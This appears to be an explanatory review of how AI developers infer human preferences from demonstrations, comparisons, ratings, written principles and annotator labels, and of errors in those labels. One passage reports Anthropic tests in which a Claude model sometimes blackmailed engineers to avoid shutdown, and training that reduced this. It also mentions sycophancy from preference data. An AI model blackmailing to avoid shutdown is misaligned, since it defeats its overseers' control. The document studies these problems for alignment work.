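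Tsakas (2023), in *Belief identification by proxy*, suggests adding a second event, the proxy, in which the person has no stake once it is settled whether it rains. Her choices can then reveal how likely she thinks the proxy is if it rains and if it stays dry, and Tsakas proves that these conditional beliefs are enough to work out her belief about rain. The method still relies on an assumption about her preferences, but it may be safer than the doubtful assumption about the value of money that it replaces, because the researcher is free to look for an event the person does not care about.

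### Changing beliefs and watching the choice

An observer can also change what the person believes. Suppose the woman trusts a forecast that gives a 50% chance of rain. If getting soaked is as bad for her as a nuisance of 10, she should now accept an umbrella with a nuisance of up to 5. If it is as bad as a nuisance of 4, her limit should be 2. One more choice would then distinguish these two cases, provided she believes the forecast and it changes nothing else about how she decides. In the doughnut case, telling her that the café is open would rule out a mistaken belief that it was closed, but not temptation.

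In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) work out when such interventions are necessary and when they succeed. In their model, an observer sees only the choices of a user who repeatedly picks among options with unknown success rates, such as places to eat, and learns from each result. Each time, the user samples a success rate for each option from their current beliefs and picks the option with the highest one, a rule known as Thompson sampling.

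Some users misperceive a fixed share of results. Suppose a user remembers every good meal as good, but also half of the bad ones. A café that serves a good meal 40% of the time then seems to serve one 70% of the time (0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6). This user behaves exactly as an accurate user would if the café really served good meals 70% of the time. Biechy and colleagues prove that no method based on the choices alone can tell the two users apart better than a guess, however many choices it has. The result applies mainly to systems that record clicks or purchases but not how they turned out, because an observer who knew how good the meals were would not be limited in this way.

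With confirmation bias, by contrast, a user becomes less likely to notice a bad result as their confidence in the option rises, so they have some chance of staying with an inferior café forever. To detect the bias, the observer arranges a run of bad results at an option the user already trusts. An unbiased user learns from these results and leaves, while a biased one disregards them and stays. If the user was confident enough at the start and the run is long enough, the observer can tell from one further choice whether the user is biased, with as small a chance of error as the observer likes.

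Biechy and colleagues note that the test can fail to detect a fixed misperception, because a user who overlooks some good meals but recognises every bad one will leave after a run of bad ones, just as an accurate user does. They also leave open whether confirmation bias could be detected just by watching users. The guarantee is so strong because the model permits only two kinds of user, both of whom choose by Thompson sampling. The observer therefore knows nearly all of the decision procedure, whereas Armstrong and Mindermann's difficulty was that it is unknown. Real users may also object to a system that deliberately gives them bad meals to find out how they think.

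### Tasks with a known goal

If researchers know what people are trying to do, they can learn how people go about it, including their mistakes. Earlier work used tasks with known goals to estimate how randomly people act, how skilled they are at driving, and how they believe a system's controls respond. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) train a network to infer reward directly from behaviour, without modelling how people make decisions.

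The training data consist of many tasks, each with some recorded behaviour and a set of situations labelled with their true rewards. One part of the network summarises the task from the behaviour, and another uses that summary to predict the reward in a new situation. Training minimises the squared error of these predictions. The behaviour need not be sensible, so a clumsy attempt or a pointing gesture can serve as well as a skilled demonstration. The method came close to the maximum score on an earlier benchmark of flawed behaviour. On simulated robot tasks, it inferred rewards about as accurately as the demonstrations allowed.

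Schwarzer and colleagues prove that with enough data their method gives the best possible prediction from the behaviour. That prediction can still be wrong, because if two goals lead to identical behaviour, it is an average of the two. The proof also requires that the behaviour in training and in use come from the same distribution. This assumption is the main concern, because researchers know the goal when someone has to move a block onto a target but not when someone chooses a career, and the mistakes people make with blocks may be a poor guide to the mistakes they make with careers. Even when people are given a goal, researchers have to trust that they are pursuing it, since a parent told to win a game of chess against a small child may be trying to lose.

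### Assumptions from how people read one another

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about which wishes are likely and what counts as roughly rational, because people often agree about each other's wishes. They call these normative assumptions, and compare their result to Hume's claim that what ought to be cannot be derived from what is. They think observation alone cannot supply these assumptions, but hope that a few would be enough.

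The post *Humans interpreting humans* develops the idea that what one person thinks about another's preferences and rationality is informative about that other person. Most people would agree that someone who turns red, shouts and throws a punch is probably angry, and that drunk people are worse at pursuing long-term plans. According to the post, they agree because people use similar mental machinery to assess one another, often the same machinery they use to assess themselves.

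The assumption easily rules out the three degenerate explanations, since no one would see the woman with her doughnut and conclude that she is indifferent to everything. It is less useful where a system most needs help, such as on the three walks that split Evans and colleagues' participants almost evenly. People can also agree and be wrong, especially about biases that psychologists have only recently discovered.

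Route planning is one of the narrow domains where a rough assumption about how people make decisions is enough, because travellers make mistakes but most are trying to arrive on time. Rawat and Rust describe a model of travellers' route preferences that Barnes and colleagues fitted to 110 million Google Maps trips. The model improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, expect that outside very narrow domains, some ambiguity and some error in the assumed decision procedure will always remain. This does not settle how far a small error in that procedure distorts the inferred rewards.

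### Whether language models already hold the assumptions

Language models learn from enormous amounts of text in which people explain what other people want and where they went wrong. The models may have picked up the normative assumptions from this text without anybody writing them down explicitly. This is compatible with Armstrong and Mindermann's theorems, because the observations the models learn from include people's interpretations of one another, and a developer who relies on the models has decided to trust those interpretations.

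In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) provide the best recent evidence that models have learned something about human preferences. They asked OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and a broadly representative sample of Americans which life they would prefer in pairs of life stories that differed in matters such as income, longevity and working conditions. The model's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did. The model's valuations of several features of a life were also similar to those derived from people's answers.

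A model can predict a person's choices better than another person's choices do just by siding with the majority. If 70% of people prefer the first of two lives, two people picked at random agree 58% of the time, while a model that always sides with the majority agrees with a randomly picked person 70% of the time. The model's accuracy may therefore reflect what is popular and little about the individual. The study also measures only how well the model predicts choices, not whether it can identify which of them were mistakes.

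*Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests* (2026) cites two studies from 2024. In one, language models misrepresented human preferences and the trade-offs between them. In the other, they assumed people were more rational than they are. Newer models may do better. But a model that overestimates people's rationality would accept that the woman at the shop door wants something, and then conclude too readily that she wants the doughnut.

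## Choosing which human data to collect

Developers can reduce some of this ambiguity by collecting different data. The woman's purchases show which lunch she picked, but asking her directly might also show whether she thought the café was open. Kinds of data differ in what they reveal, how much of people's time they take, and what a system has to assume to interpret them.

### One formula for every signal

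Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat every signal as a choice from a set of alternatives. The probability that a person gives signal c is

P(c | r, C) = exp(β r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β r(ψ(c′)))

where C is the set of signals the person could have given, the sum runs over every c′ in C, and ψ translates a signal into the behaviour it stands for. This is the Boltzmann-rational model again, but the developer now has to state what else the person could have done and what each alternative would have meant.

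With a comparison, the options and what each one stands for are obvious. A person can press an off switch or leave it alone. Pressing it stands for the robot staying where it is, and leaving it alone stands for whatever the robot was about to do, so a press is evidence that staying put is better. People can also reveal preferences without meaning to. If a path and a carpet both lead to the door and the carpet has no footprints, people have probably chosen to walk round it.

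| Signal | What the person chooses from | What the choice reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Every way they could have done the task | That this way is close to the best available |
| Correction | The original and every change they could have made | That the changed version is better |
| Comparison | Two outputs | Which is better and, over many answers, by how much |
| Rating | The points on a scale | How good one output is, on that person's scale |
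| Written principle | Everything they could have written | That one whole class of outputs is better than another |
| Click | The items they noticed | Which item looked best before they opened it |
| Thumbs-up or thumbs-down | Two buttons | Whether the output beat their expectations |
| Stated probability | Numbers from 0% to 100% | What they believe |

### Assuming the wrong alternatives

For most signals, nobody records the alternatives the person was choosing between, so developers have to guess them. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, describe a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy packaging. The shop also sells a cheaper pack with more peanuts in dull packaging, but the shopper doesn't notice it. A robot that assumes the shopper considered both packs will infer that the shopper prefers flashy packaging, high prices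 and fewer peanuts.

If C contains both packs, the robot becomes more confident with every purchase that the shopper prefers the flashy one. If C contains only the flashy pack, the top and bottom of the formula are equal, so the purchase has a probability of 1 whatever the shopper likes, and the robot learns nothing about packaging. If C contains the flashy pack and the option of going home without peanuts, the purchase shows that the peanuts were worth the price to the shopper.

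Freedman and colleagues also simulated people demonstrating routes across small grids with patches of lava, while a robot made various wrong assumptions about which routes they could have taken. The median regret was zero for every type of mistake, because the robot usually still chose an equally good route, but in a few cases the regret was very large. The worst results came when the robot assumed that the person could have taken the best route when they could not, and also left out some bad routes that they had considered. The average regret was then 2.06 and the highest was 24.7, compared with an average of 0.23 when the robot made only the first mistake. In one example with both mistakes, the person had only two bad routes and took the one with slightly less lava. Every route in the robot's set was shorter and had less lava, so the robot inferred that the person preferred longer routes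 and more lava.

Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming a large set when in doubt. This protects against the lava result, since a large set will usually contain something worse than what the person chose. It does not help in the peanut example, where the robot's set is already too large and the developer needs to know what the shopper noticed. The simulated sets were also random, so the figures don't show how often real people overlook their best option.

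### Demonstrations and corrections

A single demonstration might rule out most of the possible reward functions at once, because the person chose it over every other way of doing the task. A comparison can be relied on to rule out only half of the remaining reward functions. A developer starting with 1,000 equally likely ones would need about ten perfectly chosen comparisons to find the right one, even if the annotator never made a mistake.

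But good demonstrations are expensive, as Liu and colleagues point out, and for qualities such as tone or creativity there may be no single right answer. A demonstration also reveals preferences only if the person knew about the alternatives and could carry them out. *Data for IRL*, a post on the data that inverse reinforcement learning needs, gives the example of someone who takes a long route because they don't know about a shortcut. A system built on the assumption that they did know will infer that they enjoy something along the way.

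Some preferences also can't be learned from demonstrations, however many a developer collects. A demonstration shows which course of events is best from a given starting point, while a comparison can involve any two courses of events. The woman's walks from home show which lunch she prefers when she is at home, but not whether she would rather be at home or at the office. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves that the complete set of comparisons leaves fewer possible reward functions than the complete set of demonstrations or of corrections.

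Corrections take less work than demonstrations, although the person still has to find the fault and know how to fix it. Jeon and colleagues describe two ways to interpret a correction. The cautious one is that the corrected version is better than the original, which makes the correction an ordinary comparison. The bolder one is that the corrected version is also better than any other the person could have produced by correcting the original. Suppose a user fixes a wrong date in a letter that a chatbot drafted. The bolder interpretation implies that the user is happy with the rest of the letter, but they may just have been in a hurry. Developers usually collect corrections alongside other signals, according to *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), whereas they have often trained reward models on comparisons alone.

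### Comparisons and ratings

Comparisons are popular because people can usually say which of two answers is better even when they could not have written either. Each comparison costs little to collect, but detecting a small difference in value takes very many.

Suppose answer A is worth 1 more than answer B and β = 1, so that annotators pick A 73.1% of the time. If they had no preference, the share picking A in n comparisons would average 50%, with a standard error of 0.5/√n. A result differs from chance at the 5% level if it is at least 1.96 standard errors away from 50%. The expected result reaches that point when

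n = (1.96 × 0.5 / (0.731 − 0.5))² ≈ 18

If A is worth only 0.1 more, annotators pick it 52.5% of the time, and the same calculation gives about 1,540 comparisons. Both counts are too low to be reliable, because the actual result will fall short of the expected one about half the time. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference, a developer needs about 35 comparisons in the first case and 3,140 in the second.

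A reward model does not need this many comparisons for every pair of answers, because it can apply what it learns from one pair to others. Liu and colleagues give a formula for how much each comparison contributes. Suppose each additional correct fact raises an answer's reward by 1, and a developer wants to estimate that number. A comparison between answers that differ by d facts provides information σ(d)(1 − σ(d))d², which is 0.20 for one fact, 0.42 for two and 0.005 for ten. People choose almost at random when the answers are too similar, and nearly everyone makes the same choice when they are too different. The developer doesn't know the value of a fact in advance, so in practice they have to refine their choice of pairs as the estimate improves.

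A single rating gives some information about strength of preference, but only if annotators use the scale in the same way. If one annotator's 7 means the same as another's 9, a reward model trained on the raw numbers will treat the gap as a difference in quality, even though the two annotators might agree on every comparison.

*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) tested six types of feedback on ten simulated tasks, mostly controlling robots and cars. With 10,000 pieces of feedback of each type, at least one other type matched or beat comparisons across the tasks. Descriptions, which give one score to a whole group of similar situations, generally produced the best results. They also held up better than comparisons and ratings when the researchers added random errors. However, the simulated annotators calculated each score by averaging the true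 rewards, which no real annotator can do. The experiment is a reason to try other types of feedback with people, but it does not show that people would be good at giving them.

### Written principles

A one-sentence instruction can cover thousands of cases that annotators would otherwise have to judge separately, but working out what it means for each case is difficult. A robot told "Do not go into the water" could obey by standing still. But as Jeon and colleagues point out, someone who wanted it to stand still would have said so. Treating the instruction as a choice among possible instructions lets the robot take into account what the person did not say.

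People who write principles also fail to foresee every case. Jeon and colleagues draw on earlier work that treats a designer's reward function as evidence of what the designer wants, but reliable evidence only in the situations the designer had in mind. The same caution makes sense for written principles. They also rarely specify how strong a preference is. "Be honest" and "be kind" do not determine how harsh an honest review may be, so someone has to supply a ranking or examples.

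### Clicks and thumbs-up

Clicks cost almost nothing to collect because people produce them for their own purposes. In a 2017 post, Steinhardt and Evans noted that a website can store exactly what was on the screen and what the person did, whereas a system learning from video first has to work out what the people in it are doing. But people can click only on what the website shows them. Logs also omit people who rarely use computers and most preferences about physical activities. They include plenty of behaviour that nobody values, too. Steinhardt and Evans give the hypothetical example of a system that observes someone repeatedly forgetting a password and infers that they like resetting it.

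A thumbs-up may depend on what the user expected as well as on how good the answer is. Jeon and colleagues cite experiments in which people rewarded and punished an agent according to how well it did relative to their expectations, and their formula for this feedback compares the output with the one the person expected. Under this formula with β = 1, a user gives an answer worth 6 a thumbs-up 88% of the time if they expected one worth 4, and 12% of the time if they expected one worth 8. A chatbot could therefore receive fewer thumbs-up for the same answers as its users come to expect more.

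### Stated beliefs

An annotator who prefers the answer "Jacob Zuma" may care about accuracy but be wrong about who is president. To find out, a developer can ask how likely the annotator thinks it is that Zuma is in office. To encourage an honest reply, the developer can pay according to a proper scoring rule, under which people expect to earn the most by reporting what they believe.

The best known is the Brier score, which subtracts a penalty of (q − x)² from the payment. Here q is the reported probability, and x is 1 if the statement turns out to be true and 0 if it does not. For someone whose real belief is p, the expected penalty is

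p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term does not depend on the report, and the first is zero only when q = p. If the woman thinks there is a 20% chance of rain, she expects a penalty of 0.16 for reporting 20%, 0.20 for reporting 0% and 0.25 for reporting 50%. If the penalty were instead the distance between q and x, she would expect a penalty of 0.32 for reporting 20% and only 0.20 for reporting 0%, so she would do better to exaggerate.

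The rule works if people care only about their expected payment. Someone who dislikes risk will report a probability closer to 50% than they believe, and someone with a stake in the outcome may use the report as insurance. The rule also requires someone to find out the truth later, which is easy for a claim about the presidency of South Africa but may be impossible for a claim about which of two lives would be happier. When the rule works, people report their beliefs honestly, but those beliefs may still be false.

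### Short records and long plans

Companies have far more short records of many people than long records of any one person. Steinhardt and Evans argue that this makes long-term plans hard to infer. Suppose a student spends 99 days on boring work to pass an exam on day 100. A model that assumes the student enjoys boring work will predict the right action on 99 of the 100 days. A model that accounts for the plan can get all 100 right, but a few small errors elsewhere would make it less accurate than the wrong model.

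If a company instead records 100 such students for one day each, at different stages of their plans, it will see about 99 of them doing boring work and one sitting an exam. The data won't show that the same students do both, and recording more students would only make the proportions more precise. Steinhardt and Evans compare this with opinion polls that question different people each time. If a candidate gains two points, the polls can't show whether 2% of voters switched to her, or 6% switched to her and 4% switched away.

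Some companies do follow the same users for years, but mostly online. They may record a student reading course notes but miss the exam and the job it led to. *Data for IRL* describes a similar problem, in which a person walks to one corner of a room to pick up a key and then to another to open a chest. If the records do not show who is holding the key, a system may conclude that the person wanted to visit the first corner for its own sake.

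### Combining signals

Jeon and colleagues combine signals by multiplying their probabilities, with a separate β for each type:

P(c₁, …, cₙ | r) = Π P(cᵢ | r, Cᵢ)

Suppose the woman buys a doughnut at the shop door, where β is 1, and places an order with the café from her desk, where she chooses more carefully and β is 2. If one lunch is worth 1 more to her than the other, the purchase multiplies the odds that she prefers the doughnut by 2.7, and the order multiplies the odds that she prefers the café by 7.4. An observer who started out undecided is then 73% confident that she prefers the café. If β were the same for both choices, they would cancel out.

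Multiplying the likelihoods of different signals is correct only if the signals are independent given the reward function. Signals are therefore most useful together when their errors have different causes. For example, an annotator who believes that Zuma is president will say so in a demonstration and also prefer that answer in a comparison, so multiplying the likelihoods will count the same mistake twice.

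Different types of feedback can also fill each other's gaps. In an example from Jeon and colleagues, a designer writes a reward function for a robot arm that should move efficiently while keeping its distance from a person and a table. The function works in two training environments, but other reward functions fit that behaviour equally well, and some would bring the arm too close to the person or the table in two new environments. One corrected movement and one comparison are enough to rule out all of those.

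Another test used simulated grids and simulated people who made no mistakes. Demonstrations narrowed down the reward function quickly and then stopped helping, while comparisons took longer but were more precise. Using both led to lower regret than demonstrations alone and needed fewer questions than comparisons alone. Metz and colleagues averaged reward models trained on all six of their feedback types. The average matched the best single type on one task, but on another it did no better than a typical single type.

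### Human labels, written principles and AI feedback

Developers can also have an AI model write, rank or grade the training examples, usually by following written principles. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, says it has increased its use of such data. When it trained Claude 4 in 2025, the vast majority of its data for teaching the model to be helpful, honest and harmless was standard RLHF chat data (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026, *Teaching Claude Why*). None of it showed the model using tools to act on its own. In tests using fictional scenarios where the model did act on its own, it sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down.

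Kutasov and colleagues first trained on about 10,000 AI-written demonstrations of an assistant behaving well in similar situations, but misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. Selecting the demonstrations with the reward model from RLHF worked even worse, probably because that model was inaccurate in such situations. When the assistant in the demonstrations also explained its ethical reasons, misbehaviour fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much data. Training on conversations in which the assistant advised users about their own dilemmas worked as well as training on this larger set, with about one twenty-eighth of the data. An AI model had rewritten each answer in these conversations to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document describing the character and values it wants Claude to have. Without the rewriting, the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

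A likely explanation is that a demonstration of good behaviour fits many rules, including one that applies only to that scenario, and stating the reason eliminates more of them. Anthropic gave a similar argument in January 2026 when it replaced a list of principles with a constitution that explains the reasons behind them. Claude uses the constitution to generate conversations, answers and rankings of possible answers for training later models. People are still involved, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, lists selecting preferred answers, evaluating safety and trying to provoke bad behaviour as work for crowd workers.

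These results show that written principles and AI-written examples can change a model's behaviour more efficiently than demonstrations alone. Anthropic's tests did not measure whether the principles match what people want. An AI model can produce 1,540 comparisons in minutes, but if it misunderstands a principle, it will probably make the same mistake in all of them, and a larger sample won't reveal it. In Coyne's terms, AI feedback suits extension, which means applying the designers' judgement to more cases. It can't replace a panel whose authority comes from representing the public.

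## Errors in people's answers and how to detect them

When human annotators share a mistake, collecting more labels from them makes the wrong answer look more certain. More labels help when the errors are random, meaning they are as likely to go one way as the other.

Suppose 60% of annotators would prefer answer A to answer B if they judged carefully, but one label in five comes from a careless annotator. If the careless annotators pick at random, A's expected share is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 58%. The majority of 101 labels then favours A about 95% of the time, and the majority of 10,001 practically always does. Suppose instead that B is longer and the careless annotators always pick the longer answer. A's expected share is then 0.8 × 0.6 = 48%. The majority of 101 labels favours B about 66% of the time, and the majority of 10,001 is almost certain to favour B.

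Random errors still make the reward model underestimate how much people prefer A to B, although it ranks the two correctly. When the data include answers chosen by coin toss, the reward gap settles at log(0.58/0.42), or 0.32, instead of the 0.41 that careful judgements alone would give.

Errors can also be correlated, for instance because everyone on a shift is tired at the same time. If every pair of labels has a correlation of ρ, then n labels are equivalent to n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. With ρ = 0.05, a thousand labels are equivalent to about 20 independent ones, and so are a million. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, distinguish this problem from a lasting shift in annotators' state of mind. Moods that vary around a stable average behave like extra noise, but averaging doesn't remove a shift that pushes most annotators the same way,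 even if their errors are independent.

### Four kinds of answer

A label may be unreliable because the annotator had no preference to report. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) draws on sixty years of research into surveys and decision-making to place annotators' answers on a spectrum, from those that carry no information about what people value to those that carry a great deal.

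People who have no opinion on a question (a "non-attitude") often answer it anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. In a 1964 study, Philip Converse found that when the same people answered the same political questions at different times, their answers to several of the questions were only weakly correlated. Adding a "don't know" option to a survey can change the results greatly.

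Constructed preferences are those people form on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind. They carry some information, but a different setting can bring other considerations to mind and so produce a different answer. In some experiments, people choose A over B but then rate B higher. They also respond differently to a 90% survival rate and a 10% death rate, although the two are equivalent.

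Measurement artefacts come from the task itself, as when an annotator misunderstands the scale or doesn't read the answer. Genuine preferences are the most informative. They tend to stay the same over time and across wordings, and they predict what people do.

| Kind of answer | One annotator's scores for the same item (out of 100) | Recommended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 10, 50 and 100 for "Hi there! How can I help you today?" | Exclude it or give it less weight |
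| Constructed preference | 87 and 54 for a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model | Improve the question and interpret the answer with caution |
| Measurement artefact | 47 and 1 for a reply that only repeated the question | Fix the task or screen annotators |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 63 and 85 for a reply agreeing with a political statement | Train on it |

Ghafouri and colleagues propose four tests. An annotator can score the same item at two different times, score two wordings of the same request, compare the same two answers in the opposite order, or answer several questions that involve the same value. For the first three, the result is the share of repeated items on which the annotator's two answers match:

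consistency = (1/N) Σ 1[ |r₁(x) − r₂(x)| ≤ τ ]

Here r₁(x) and r₂(x) are the two scores for item x, N is the number of repeated items, and the bracket equals 1 if the scores are within τ points of each other and 0 otherwise. On a 100-point scale, τ might be 15. For a choice between two options, the answers must be identical, and guessing would produce a consistency near 50%. For questions about a shared value, the test is how strongly the answers correlate.

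People with genuine preferences can also fail these tests. Someone with a mild preference who picks A 73% of the time will answer a repeated question the same way only 0.73² + 0.27² = 61% of the time. By the same calculation as for comparisons, a developer would need about 84 repeated questions to distinguish this person from someone who guesses. A developer who repeats a few questions can therefore learn a lot about a large group of annotators, but little about each individual. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who picks A in 75% of contexts may have a weak preference worth training on.

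### How often annotators contradict themselves

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for pairs of very similar items that the same person had scored. They used PRISM, the source of the South Africa example, and PluriHarms, in which people rate how harmful requests to an AI system are. The two scores differed by at least 15 points in 20% of the PRISM pairs and 36% of the PluriHarms pairs. The median annotator's scores differed by that much on 56% of their pairs in PRISM and 37% in PluriHarms, so the inconsistency did not come from a few careless people.

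In 44 of the PRISM cases, the prompt, reply and model were identical. The researchers classified 25 of these as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artefacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. These proportions apply only to contradictions, not to labels in general. They also depend on the researchers' judgement about whether anyone could plausibly have a preference. The researchers classified all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar exchanges as non-attitudes because they could not think of a reason to prefer one score to another. But PRISM's annotators often scored several models' replies side by side, so a plain greeting may look better next to a bad reply than next to a charming one.

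PluriHarms compared 100 annotators' harm scores on seven pairs of requests. In three pairs, the requests had the same meaning but different wording, and 17% of the paired scores differed by more than 30 points. In the other four, one request was clearly worse, but in 8% of cases the annotator scored it at least 15 points less harmful than the other. One annotator gave 100 to a request for a description of children tormenting a cat and 6 to a more graphic version.

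In the most striking example, one annotator scored two requests for help with overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, giving the first 100 and the second 0. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret this as a preference constructed from surface wording. However, the second request mentioned maximising power output, which may sound like ordinary engineering to someone who knows little about reactors. The annotator could have firmly preferred to avoid nuclear accidents but had a false belief about what the request would lead to. Explaining the request might correct that belief, but better wording would not.

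### Removing inconsistent annotators

In PluriHarms, less consistent annotators tended to rate requests as less harmful, so their errors did not average out. The more consistent half of annotators rated requests 13 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half, and inconsistency had a correlation of −0.65 with the average harm rating. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

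Removing any sizeable group will flip some close verdicts, especially when few people have rated each prompt. The 13-point gap is better evidence of a systematic difference, though part of it may come from how the researchers measured consistency. People who score nearly every request close to 100 have much less room to contradict themselves than people who use the middle of the scale. The flipped verdicts show that the choice of annotators matters a great deal, but not which verdicts were right. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would produce a better reward model.

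They also reject inattention as the explanation, since the contradictions persisted among annotators who passed attention checks. They couldn't predict who would be inconsistent from demographic, political or psychological characteristics. A developer therefore can't screen out inconsistent annotators at recruitment and has to include repeated questions in the data. Most widely used preference datasets have none. Outsiders often can't check for inconsistency at all because, according to Nathan Lambert's online book on RLHF, no open model has come with fully open human preference data as of 2026.

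### Experts who interpret the question differently

Consistency tests can miss annotators who interpret a question differently from how the developer intended. For example, one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third practical. Each will answer consistently, and the developer may mistake their disagreement for a difference in values.

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) found that expertise does not prevent this. Three certified psychiatrists scored 360 AI-written replies to invented messages about mental health, on eight qualities such as empathy and potential harm. They had detailed descriptions of every point on the five-point scales and attended a 90-minute session to practise and discuss their differences.

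The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the replies and not from who scored them. It ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 across the eight qualities, and a common guideline classes anything below 0.40 as poor. For all the scores together it was 0.269. Averaging n psychiatrists raises this figure to

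n × 0.269 / (1 + (n − 1) × 0.269)

which is 0.525 for three. It would take nine to reach 0.75, the guideline's threshold for excellent. But that average would be a reliable measure of what nine psychiatrists think on average, which could be a standard that none of them applies.

The psychiatrists disagreed most about replies that risked reinforcing hallucinations or supporting suicidal thoughts, and least about those that risked punishing behaviour linked to ADHD. The average deviation was 0.60 points for suicidal thoughts and 0.46 for ADHD, a fairly small gap that is unlikely to be due to chance. Low correlations can also exaggerate disagreement when the replies are of similar quality, because there is little real variation to detect. Three psychiatrists are too few to show how much the profession disagrees.

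The interviews are more informative than the averages. Agreement was lowest on "boundaries and ethical disclaimers". One psychiatrist gave 92% of the replies a 2 out of 5 because they didn't explicitly remind the user that the advice came from an AI and not a professional. Another was satisfied if a reply didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. The second psychiatrist gave 170 replies a 4, and the first gave 163 of those a 2. Asking each psychiatrist the same questions again would have shown both to be reliable.

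Instead of using this scale, a developer could ask separately whether the reply says it comes from an AI and whether it suggests professional help. The psychiatrists would probably agree on both answers. They would still disagree about whether the reminder is necessary, but the developer would then know that they disagree about values.

### Biases and surface features

Some errors affect most people in the same way. In one experiment, Tversky and Kahneman described Linda, a bright, outspoken woman who had been active against discrimination as a student. Most people thought she was more likely to be a bank teller active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. That can't be true, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Asking the same people again might get the same wrong answer, and asking more people would make a majority for it more likely. Expertise doesn't remove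 such biases. A doctor who sees asthma in a patient's notes may give too little weight to later signs of heart failure.

Annotators also respond to features only loosely related to quality. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite an analysis of existing preference data by Sharma and colleagues, which found that answers matching a user's views were more likely to win comparisons. This helps explain why systems trained on such data can become sycophantic. A confident tone may also sway annotators. AISI notes that non-experts can use the tone, confidence or crispness of an expert's message to judge how far to trust the expert, and asks whether AI models give comparable signals. Until someone finds such signals, confidence is a risky guide, because a language model can write a false answer as confidently as a true one.

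A developer can measure a liking for length by adding it to the Boltzmann-rational formula:

P(A over B) = σ(u(A) − u(B) + λ(ℓ(A) − ℓ(B)))

where ℓ is an answer's length in hundreds of words and λ is how much annotators favour each extra hundred for its own sake. If λ is 0.5, an answer that is worse by 1 but 300 words longer wins 62% of the time. Ordinary comparisons do not determine λ, because longer answers may also contain more useful material. The developer needs pairs that differ in length but not in substance, such as an answer and a padded version of it. The same approach works for tone, using a confident and a hesitant version of the same claim.

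Fatigue and distress are plausible sources of error, but there is less evidence about them. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk hypothesise that sustained strain may change which answers annotators reward, for instance if the same workers move between labelling disturbing material and ranking chatbot replies. Most public evidence about strain comes from content moderation and safety labelling, and preference datasets rarely record how long someone had been working, when they took breaks or what they had just read. An easy first test would be to repeat some questions from the start of a shift at the end, in random order. AISI raises a related concern about auditors who look for rare failures in AI systems, since it is hard to stay attentive when nearly everything is fine.

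### People who know they are training a machine

People may also change their answers on purpose. *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023) tested this with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split $10 and neither player gets anything if the other rejects the offer. Each participant responded to 24 offers of between $1 and $6, half supposedly from an AI system and half from another person. The researchers told 110 participants that their choices would train an AI system they would meet in a later session, and told a control group of 103 nothing about training.

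The people training AI rejected more offers of $3 or less. The test statistics imply a modest difference of about 0.36 standard deviations. In a second experiment, some participants learned that only other people would face the AI they trained. They rejected unfair offers about as often as those who expected to face it themselves, and both groups differed from the control group by 0.6 to 0.7 standard deviations. So the participants were not just trying to get better offers later.

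Participants in these experiments received 5% of their earnings from one randomly chosen round, so rejecting an unfair offer cost them at most 15 cents. People generally accept more unfair offers when more money is at stake. The training groups also saw a picture of a webcam as a reminder, and feeling watched could account for part of the effect.

The change in behaviour can outlast the training. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (2024), by the same researchers, reported five experiments with roughly 200 to 300 participants each, according to WashU. Government Technology reported that when people returned two or three days later, those who had trained AI still rejected unfair offers, even though the researchers had told them their choices were no longer used for training. A developer who wants to record how a person normally chooses may therefore get altered choices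 if that person has already taken part in a training session.

*Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (2025) reports three further experiments. This time, the AI system would learn to respond to proposals, and participants could have earned more, both immediately and later, by accepting unfair offers, but they still rejected such offers. This suggests that participants were not calculating, and Treiman and colleagues interpret it as a sign of intuition.

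Whether this is an error depends on what the label is meant to measure. A developer who uses the training group's choices to predict how people respond to a low offer will overestimate how often they reject it. If the aim is to learn how people think an AI system should behave, those choices may be the better data. But not everyone who trains AI wants it to be fair. In 2016, Twitter users deliberately taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to produce racist and sexist messages, and Microsoft shut it down within 16 hours of its release.

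### Asking better questions

Some systematic errors are easy to turn into random ones. In the example at the start of this section, suppose the careless 20% always pick the first answer on the screen instead of the longer one. If B always comes first, A's share is 48% and most labels favour the wrong answer. If the order is random, half of the careless labels go to each answer, and A's share returns to 58%. Showing some annotators the same pair in both orders also reveals how many of them choose by position.

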